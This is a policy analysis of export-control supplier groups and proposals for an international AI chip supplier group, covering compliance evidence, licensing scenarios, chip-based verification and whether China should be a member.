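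Suppliers can also offer a material benefit for compliance. The Stimson Center describes how the main weapons treaties tried to bridge the divide between rich and poor countries by making it easier to obtain technology for peaceful uses. The clearest example came after India's nuclear test in 1974, when the United States and Canada threatened to withhold nuclear technology and materials from Italy, Japan and South Korea unless they ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty. All three ratified within about two years. This could also be seen as pressure, since the benefit was continued access to something these countries needed.

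China's response to Nvidia's H200 chip is the best counterexample. *Export Controls Beyond Security*, a 2026 consultancy brief by Mariani, notes that Washington approved sales of the chip to China and that Beijing then restricted imports to protect its own industry. A benefit is worth less to a buyer who expects the seller to withdraw it. Singapore also has reason to expect this, since it faced a new licence requirement within days of signing an American-led declaration on AI security.

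The table sets the main cases against the six conditions.

| Case | Treaty against the harm | Aimed at a harm, not a rival | Published rules | Stated admission criteria | Same terms for friends | Benefit for compliance | Signs of acceptance or rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1978 to 2008 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Yes | Treaty members endorse its main condition in 1995; developing states criticise the group |
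| Nuclear Suppliers Group since 2008 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | India follows the guidelines; six adherents; Pakistan demands equal terms |
| Australia Group | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Weak | Many states copy the lists; few adhere; Iran rejects the controls |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Weak | Taiwan, Singapore and Israel use similar controls; Montenegro wants to join |
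| Chipmaking equipment controls since 2022 | No | Only in the Dutch and Japanese texts | National rules only | No | No | For allies only | China protests, stockpiles and develops substitutes |
| American chip rules for buyer countries | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes, but insecure | India and Israel complain; Malaysia complies but seeks a joint response |

The older groups meet more of the conditions and have more willing imitators, as one would expect if the conditions mattered. But the table has only six rows, two of them for the same group, while six conditions that can each be met or unmet allow 64 combinations. The conditions also tend to occur together. The groups with a treaty behind them also publish their rules and name no rival, so these cases can't show which of the three led outside states to accept them.

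The cases are also not independent, because the United States belongs to all four groups and wrote most of the chip rules, the groups' memberships overlap, and Resolution 1540 encouraged states to adopt every group's list at once. A government may also resist chip controls, however fair, because it wants advanced chips far more than it ever wanted thiodiglycol. Finally, the chip controls are only a few years old, while the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines had been public for 17 years when the treaty conference endorsed the group's main condition in 1995.

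### Why non-members copy the lists

A government may copy a supplier group's list because it agrees with it, wants better access to trade, received foreign help to write its law, or is giving way to pressure. Researchers have tried to separate these reasons, with limited success.

Conroy (2017), in *Nonproliferation Regime Compliance*, used regressions to test whether the rule of law, political competition and compliance by other states in the region predict a state's compliance with non-proliferation rules in general and its implementation of Resolution 1540 in particular. The rule of law and regional compliance were both strongly related to the outcomes. The link with the rule of law suggests another motive, which is that some governments carry out the resolution because it is binding, whatever they think of the suppliers. However, the link between the rule of law and implementation of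 Resolution 1540 disappears when the rule of law is measured by how much of its money a population keeps in banks, while the link with regional compliance remains.

A regional pattern could arise because neighbours persuade each other, take part in the same training programme, or compete for investors who prefer countries with reliable controls. Conroy also studied three countries that did not fit the predictions. Argentina and South Africa complied much better than expected and much better than their neighbours, while Malaysia did worse than expected. Conroy concludes that regional compliance is the better guide to how individual countries comply, but it does not explain Argentina or South Africa.

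A mixture of inducement and domestic politics seems to have led Malaysia to adopt comprehensive export controls in 2010, six years after news broke that the Khan network had been making parts for Libya's nuclear programme near Kuala Lumpur. Malaysia had little security to gain from the controls and feared losing trade. But the United States offered closer political and economic relations, which a new prime minister wanted.

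Donkervoort, in a thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam, looked for the effect of market access more directly. Some of the European Union's agreements with other countries contain a clause on preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Countries with the clause did somewhat better than similar countries without it at developing export controls and keeping their existing commitments, though the evidence was thin. Most improvements came after the agreement was in place, whereas governments acting to gain market access would be expected to improve before signing. The timing fits better with European help, or with a wish to keep the trade terms.

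Foreign help matters in some cases. Brockmann lists Singapore and the Philippines among the states that built advanced control systems while taking part in American, European or other assistance programmes. He also cites research suggesting that states with comprehensive controls become more trusted partners in high-technology trade. A government could want that trust without having a view on who should write the rules.

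Conviction may explain the behaviour of rich countries better than that of poor ones. Heim (2003), in *Explaining Regime Formation*, found that a shared liberal identity accounted for how developed states behaved towards the Wassenaar Arrangement, but not for how developing states did. A further test of whether developing states were following their material interests gave mixed results. China openly mocked export controls before 1992 and then began to build its own system. West (2007), in *Putting Reins on the Dragon*, considers nine possible reasons for the change.

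United Nations votes give a rough indication of whether states agree with the controls in principle. No member of the Australia Group voted for China's resolutions on peaceful uses in 2021, 2022 or 2024, but India abstained all three times, and Argentina abstained twice before voting against the 2024 resolution. Kazakhstan follows the rules but supports the resolutions. A state can therefore follow the rules, or even belong to the group that writes them, and still have serious doubts about the system.

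Aid, trade and legal duty seem to explain adoption by developing countries better than agreement with the suppliers does. Adoption for these reasons still helps the suppliers, because a customs officer can stop a shipment under a law the government passed for a trade deal. But Buchanan and Keohane argue that support based on moral reasons may last longer, since interests change and threats lose credibility.

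### Whether a monopoly needs acceptance

A supplier with a true monopoly might reasonably ignore whether outside states accept its rules, because a buyer who resents a refusal still cannot get the machine anywhere else. Suppliers win acceptance with seats, quotas, explanations and promises of access, and a dishonest buyer can exploit each of them. The government that the suppliers most want to stop will reject the rule however fair it is. Persuading the others takes years, and the target can keep buying in the meantime, which is partly why the United States acted alone in October 2022.

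The history of missiles gives this view some support. Cupitt's *Export Controls and Missile Technology Transfers*, a working paper for an American commission on the missile threat, observes that few emerging regional powers can develop long-range missiles without substantial foreign help. Those with their own programmes began with such help and remained technologically behind the United States and its allies. Suppliers could hold these programmes back by refusing to help, whether or not the buyers thought the refusals fair.

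But a monopoly may not last. Hall and Wylie (2010), in *Arms export controls and the proliferation of military technology*, studied what happened when the United States denied Australia electronic equipment that protects fighter aircraft. Australia, a close ally, spent many years developing a substitute and had some success. A rival has much more reason to make that effort, as China has done with lithography. The long delay partly supports the monopoly view, since the refusal may have achieved its purpose before a substitute is ready. The result is still poor for a supplier that wanted lasting control, because the former customer may become a competitor with no duty to follow the old rules.

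Evasion can weaken a monopoly much sooner. Starks (2024), in *Investigating 21st Century Proliferation Pathways*, collected more than 800 American cases of illegal exports from 2007 to 2022 and traced the countries the goods passed through. States with more globalised economies were more likely to be involved in illegal dual-use trade. The evidence was mixed on whether states belonging to more supplier groups were also more likely to receive such goods. If they were, smugglers may prefer places that exporters trust, or these states may have more industry that needs the items. The data cover only violations that American authorities discovered and published, so they are a poor guide to how much smuggling succeeds. They do show that controlling the first sale is not enough, because officials in other countries have to monitor what happens to the goods afterwards.

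A buyer may also have a monopoly of its own. Mariani reports that the United States paused its Affiliates Rule, which extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to their subsidiaries, under pressure from China's controls on rare earths. American suppliers still had their technological lead, but their government decided that the consequences of using it were too serious.

The monopoly view is most convincing for EUV machines, which are hard to smuggle and depend on their only maker for servicing. The suppliers can do without China's acceptance at least until a Chinese machine works in a factory, provided they can withstand China's retaliation. They still need the Dutch government's agreement, because it licenses the exports.

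AI chips are different because an importer can easily resell them or rent them out. To find out who is using them, the United States needs help from officials in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Those officials have less reason to investigate thoroughly if they think the rule is unfair.

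## Proposals for an AI supplier group

No government has yet set up a supplier group for AI, but researchers, policy writers and the heads of two AI companies have proposed versions of one. They disagree about its purpose. Some want to keep China from making or buying advanced chips. Others want to use control of the chip supply to make every country, including China, accept limits on how companies train powerful models.

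### The main designs

Belfield proposed a Secure Chips Agreement in 2024 as part of a larger plan. A new International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would write safety and security standards for training the most powerful models and check whether countries followed them. Parties to the agreement would refuse to sell large quantities of the best AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. A country that later complied could start buying again. This resembles the Nuclear Suppliers Group's full-scope condition, because under both, a buyer must accept oversight of its whole industry to get supplies.

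Belfield proposes building the agreement in four stages. Suppliers would first give each chip an identity number and record its owners in a registry, which could begin with reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The second stage would add random audits and a chain of custody, which makes the last recorded holder responsible for a missing chip. The third would add security features inside the chips. Suppliers would not withhold chips from countries outside the agency until the fourth stage, so the first three could start before the agency existed. Belfield expects critics to call the arrangement unfair, as they do the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and big importers such as Saudi Arabia to resent it.

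*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) cites the Wassenaar Arrangement as a model, along with the nuclear and chemical treaties. It aims to make it possible to stop any training run in the world that exceeds a set amount of computation. Export controls cannot stop a country from using chips it already has or makes itself, so the paper also proposes limits on chip production, a global registry and hardware that blocks training runs above the computation limit.

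Just Security's 2026 essay *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* calls for a "CoCom 2.0" of the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. The group would begin with chipmaking equipment and extend to the rest of the supply chain. The essay criticises Wassenaar for its consensus rule and for leaving licensing decisions to each member, but does not explain how the new group would make decisions. It proposes rewarding allies through trade agreements, one of which already gives Taiwan better access to the American market in return for adopting the foreign direct product rule. The MATCH Act would penalise allies that do not cooperate. A 1951 American law set a precedent by threatening to cut off aid to countries that let controlled goods reach the Soviet bloc.

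At the G7 summit in June 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked leaders to back an American-led coalition to set rules for AI. Quartz (2026) reports that Amodei wanted coordinated limits on chip exports to China and a shared framework for access to the most powerful models. Both companies compete with Chinese developers, so they would gain commercially from the export limits. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI called for an international testing forum and that the leaders made no binding commitments.

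Of the proposals, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has the membership least like the others. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the size of training runs, track chips and ban some research.

| Proposal | Members | Controlled items | Who decides | Offer to outside states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
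| Belfield | Five supplier states at the core; China probably outside | Best AI chips and the tools to make them | An agency judges compliance | Chips in return for accepting safeguards |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Potentially all states | Chips, their production and large training runs | Regulators, with an expert panel to revise the threshold | A shared reduction in danger |
| Just Security | Six supplier states | Chipmaking equipment first | Not specified | None for China; trade terms for allies that align |
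| Amodei and Hassabis | American-led coalition | Chips for China and access to the strongest models | Not specified | Not specified |
| *An International Agreement* | Coalition led by the United States and China | Chips, large training runs and dangerous research | The coalition | Continued use of current AI |

Pax Silica comes closest to starting on any of these proposals. According to Radar Digital, its San Francisco Declaration defines sensitive technologies as software, materials, components, knowledge and processes whose improper transfer could create economic, military or intelligence risks. This definition is too broad for a licensing officer to use, because almost any part of a data centre might fit it. But the group's membership may become more suitable. A mid-November 2026 report on the Thai news site RYT9 cites an American official who expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands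 and the European Commission to sign the following week.

European governments had hesitated until then. In April, *EU splits on US-led initiative* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described a choice between better access to AI chips and greater dependence on the United States.

### One order of 20,000 chips

Suppose a Malaysian company orders 20,000 AI chips for a data centre in Johor and says it will rent them to local banks and hospitals. Each chip matches Nvidia's H100, which can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If the chips ran at 40 percent of that speed, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, Belfield's threshold for frontier training, in about five months.

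The company would need a licence under current American rules. In an alternative scenario, the United States and South Korea belong to an AI supplier group, and firms in both countries sell comparable chips.

If the group copied the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules for reactors, American officials would first ask whether Malaysia had accepted inspection of all its large data centres. No inspectorate exists, so no country could meet this condition, and the group would have to refuse every buyer or wait for something like Belfield's agency. Once the agency existed, Malaysia's government would also have to promise that nobody would put the chips to a forbidden use or re-export them without permission. Officials could still refuse if they had intelligence against the buyer.

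Under the Australia Group's rules, officials would concentrate on the company, checking who owns it, whether any banks and hospitals have signed contracts, and whether those customers need 20,000 chips. If they discovered that a major shareholder had once sent servers on to China, they would refuse the licence and notify South Korea, which would then have to consult them before approving an "essentially identical" export. But a Korean chip has a different design, so on a literal reading South Korea could license it without consulting anyone. An AI group would have to define "essentially identical" by performance.

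Wassenaar's rules would be the least restrictive. South Korea could license the same order immediately, and would have to tell the United States afterwards only if the group had listed the chips as sensitive.

Suppose the company gets its chips and, a year later, rents the whole data centre to a Chinese developer. A ban on re-export would not prevent this, because no chip has crossed a border.

| Situation | Nuclear Suppliers Group rules | Australia Group rules | Wassenaar rules |
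|---|---|---|---|
| Honest buyer, but no inspection of Malaysian data centres | Refusal | Probable approval | Each member decides |
| The United States refuses; South Korea wants to sell | South Korea must consult first | South Korea must consult first if the export is "essentially identical" | South Korea may sell and report later, or not at all |
| The buyer later rents the chips to a Chinese developer | Malaysia may have broken its promise about use, so suppliers can suspend deliveries | The buyer has broken its stated end use, which counts against its next order | No common response |

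The Australia Group's rules would be the easiest to adopt now, because they need no inspection body. The nuclear rules deal better with rented chips, because the promise they require covers how the chips are used as well as where they are. But that promise would be meaningful only if the group had agreed which uses to forbid.

### Where AI differs from older controlled goods

The weapons treaties settle that question for the nuclear and chemical groups. A licensing officer can ask whether a pump will help make a bomb, and nearly every government accepts that it should not. The AI proposals differ on chips. Belfield would forbid frontier training without proper safeguards, whereas Al Ramiah and colleagues would forbid any training above the limit, however careful the developer. The Just Security proposal is also meant to stop China from dominating the market for the ordinary chips in cars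 and refrigerators. A Malaysian company that could promise not to help build a weapon could hardly promise not to help a Chinese competitor of some American firm, because most of its customers compete with other companies.

In *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, Calcara and Meyers (2026) find the same confusion in American policy, which has three partly competing aims: denying technology to adversaries, preserving American industry's lead and gaining leverage in trade talks. An ally could support the first aim but reasonably refuse to make sacrifices for the other two.

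Another difficulty is that technical thresholds for AI can become outdated quickly, whereas a definition of a dangerous valve can last for decades. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the computation used to train the largest models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, the largest training runs would become 64 times larger in three years, which is how long it can take to add a new technology to the Wassenaar list, according to CSIS.

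A limit that covers only the best chips today will become too strict as the industry improves, because it will cover ordinary chips too, and firms will complain about needless licences. A limit on training becomes too weak over time, since better methods let developers produce an equally capable model with less computation. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore propose lowering the training limit whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less computation than earlier models needed. A group could hardly do this if every change needed a consensus of governments at an annual meeting, so its members would have to let technical experts make routine changes, somewhat as the Australia Group does.

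Rapid improvement in chips also gives suppliers an advantage. Belfield points out that the best chips are hard to stockpile because newer generations soon outclass them. A buyer that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying new chips, so suppliers can reconsider its access every year or two.

Renting weakens this advantage. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it needed its November rule because data centres in third countries could otherwise circumvent controls on shipments. For rented computing, the supplier is whoever runs the data centre, so a group of chipmaking countries would leave out many of the governments it needs. Malaysia would have to join, or at least follow the rules as an adherent. Data centre companies could identify their customers as banks do, but Ansari notes that a customer refused by one company can divide its work among several. Members could then share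 notices about refused customers, which no existing group does for rented computing.

AI models are an even harder case. A government can restrict a model that runs only on its developer's computers. In June 2026 President Trump ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled them for all users. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* reports that officials then discussed an exception for "trusted partners". Andrea Renda, a researcher at a Brussels think tank, told Fortune (2026) that the other six G7 governments were "quite annoyed and upset". The United States had shown that it could cut off allies as well as rivals, which made an American-led group less attractive to the governments it would need.

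A supplier group's control over a model ends when someone steals its weights or the developer publishes them, because no government can recall the copies. The group could therefore delay the model's spread but not reverse it.

Finally, AI chips have far more civilian buyers than nuclear equipment does. Belfield and his co-authors estimated that the best AI chips were less than 1 percent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so a group could ignore phones, cars and most computers. But orders for the best chips are very large. In November 2026 the United States agreed to let Qatar buy American chips worth tens of billions of dollars, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). A chip company that refuses an order may lose a major customer, while a chemical company loses little by refusing a suspicious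 one. Members of an AI group would therefore be more tempted to undercut each other than the Australia Group's members are.

### What verification built into chips could add

Supplier groups have no inspectors, but the chips themselves might provide some of the information that inspectors would gather. A United Nations brief (2025) describes verification for frontier AI as the ability to attest to claims about its development and use, such as the size of a training run or the results of safety tests.

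Checking a chip's location is the most practical step. Suppose a server in Singapore sends a coded challenge that only a particular chip in Johor can answer. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 2 milliseconds means the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. Ansari considers software for this possible in the near term, and cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than a million dollars over several years. H100s already have secure components that could run the software.

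A location check would have caught a company that secretly shipped the 20,000 chips to China, but not one that kept them in Johor and rented them to a Chinese developer. To detect the rental, suppliers would need to know what the chips were computing and for whom. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But the data centres involved were cooperating, and nobody has systematically tested the method against operators who disguise their work.

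A more ambitious design would count a chip's operations and stop it at a limit. In one version, the chip must renew a digital licence periodically and slows to 1 percent of its normal speed if the licence expires. Ansari says such off-switches and secure metering need research. The paper cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years before enough chips have the feature. If companies started in January 2027, metering would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then, China or other countries might make enough of their own chips to avoid the system.

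The off-switch also creates a political problem. If the US government issued the licences, it could shut down a Malaysian hospital's computing over a tariff dispute. Several governments could share the power, but nobody has worked out the details.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider what rivals would need before they trusted this kind of hardware. Their design seals the AI chip in a case with a second processor, called a guarantee processor, that records or limits the chip's work. The United States and China could each build a guarantee processor and put both in every device, which would lock if the two processors disagreed. Neither country would have to trust the other's processor, but both would have to trust the sealed case. Inspectors would watch the factories and take apart a random sample of finished devices.

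Examining one device in a thousand would give a 63 percent chance of finding at least one compromised device if there were 1,000 of them, and near certainty if there were 20,000. Sampling at this rate works well against a country that wants to train a large model in secret, since it must tamper with many devices, but badly against a thief who wants to copy a model's weights, because Aarne and Petrie think one compromised device may be enough.

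Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to reveal tampering, as the IAEA's seals do, rather than make it impossible. That is a realistic standard for a supplier group, which can refuse a customer's next order when it finds evidence of tampering. For the next few years, though, a group would have to rely mainly on customer records, visits to data centres and location checks, of which only the location checks depend on the chips.

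### Whether China should be a member

A group without China would be easier to form. A few allied governments control the machines and memory that Chinese chipmakers need most, and they could warn each other about Chinese buyers without revealing their sources to Beijing. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most important controllable factor in whether China catches up in AI. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, but its claim is consistent with the effects of equipment controls, which seem to have made advanced chips scarcer in China.

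The weakness of such a group is that some members would lose much more than others. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, argues that the United States must offset these losses if it wants the cooperation to last. Retaliation can also hurt countries that had no part in a decision. In 2025 the Dutch government took back control of Nexperia, a chip company, partly under American pressure. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* describes how China's response disrupted supply chains and shut down Honda plants in Mexico.

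Allies also doubt that the United States will keep its own promises. Calcara and Meyers report European fears that any part of American policy could change in a deal with China. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200 chips in China in return for a 25 percent fee. If the Dutch government gave up ASML's sales to China for a common policy, Washington might later let American companies resume theirs. The MATCH Act would bind the Netherlands more firmly than it would bind the American president's policy on chips.

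The case for including China rests on safety. A model that escapes human control or helps someone make a pathogen is dangerous whichever country trained it. Chinese organisations also make frontier models, and a group of American allies would have no say over how they do so. Withholding chips may slow these organisations down, but it does not make them test their models. China could also benefit from an agreement. Belfield notes that his plan would let China regain access to chips if its compliance were verified, which the present controls do not.

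China would probably demand a veto in return for joining. The effect of a veto depends on what happens when members disagree. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, Russia can block additions to the control list but cannot remove existing entries alone. If an AI agreement set a limit on training that stayed in force until all members agreed to change it, China could not abolish the limit alone. But it could block a reduction, and a fixed limit would permit more capable models each year as training methods improved. Members could address this by agreeing in advance on a formula for lowering the limit, so that they would need consensus to stop a reduction instead of to make one. The United States would have to accept the same restriction, and it might be no more willing than China.

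China's record gives some support to both sides of this argument. It has helped revise the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control lists, so it can do useful technical work with rivals. But it has also used the group's consensus rule to keep India out. The United States is also very unlikely to discuss secret intelligence about chip smuggling to China in front of Chinese officials.

The alternative is for the United States to act without a group. American companies supply most AI chips, and the country has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). The United States can therefore set its own conditions, change them as technology changes and bargain separately with each buyer, as it did with Qatar. It does not have to wait for other countries to agree or accept their vetoes. If only chips are considered, this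 is a strong argument against a group, since a group helps least when one country already has most of the supply.

In response to American dominance, the Blueprint instead proposes that middle powers develop frontier models together, so that neither the United States nor China can dictate terms to them. They would still need chips from outside the group, at least at first. Calcara and Meyers consider a grand agreement between the United States and the European Union unfeasible for now. They suggest regular talks, joint planning for how to respond to Chinese retaliation, and cooperation on older chips, where the two sides' interests are closer.

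Acting alone works less well for the United States on chipmaking machines, because the Netherlands and Japan can refuse to cooperate, and on rented computing, because foreign officials have to watch the data centres. A small group without China is the better choice for the machines. AI safety needs a separate agreement with China, and the wording of the supplier group's agreement could determine whether that is possible. China could, in principle, meet a condition that every buyer accept inspection of large training runs. But if the group's aim were to limit China's technological power, as Just Security proposes, opening its data centres would not get China any chips, so it would have no reason to do so.
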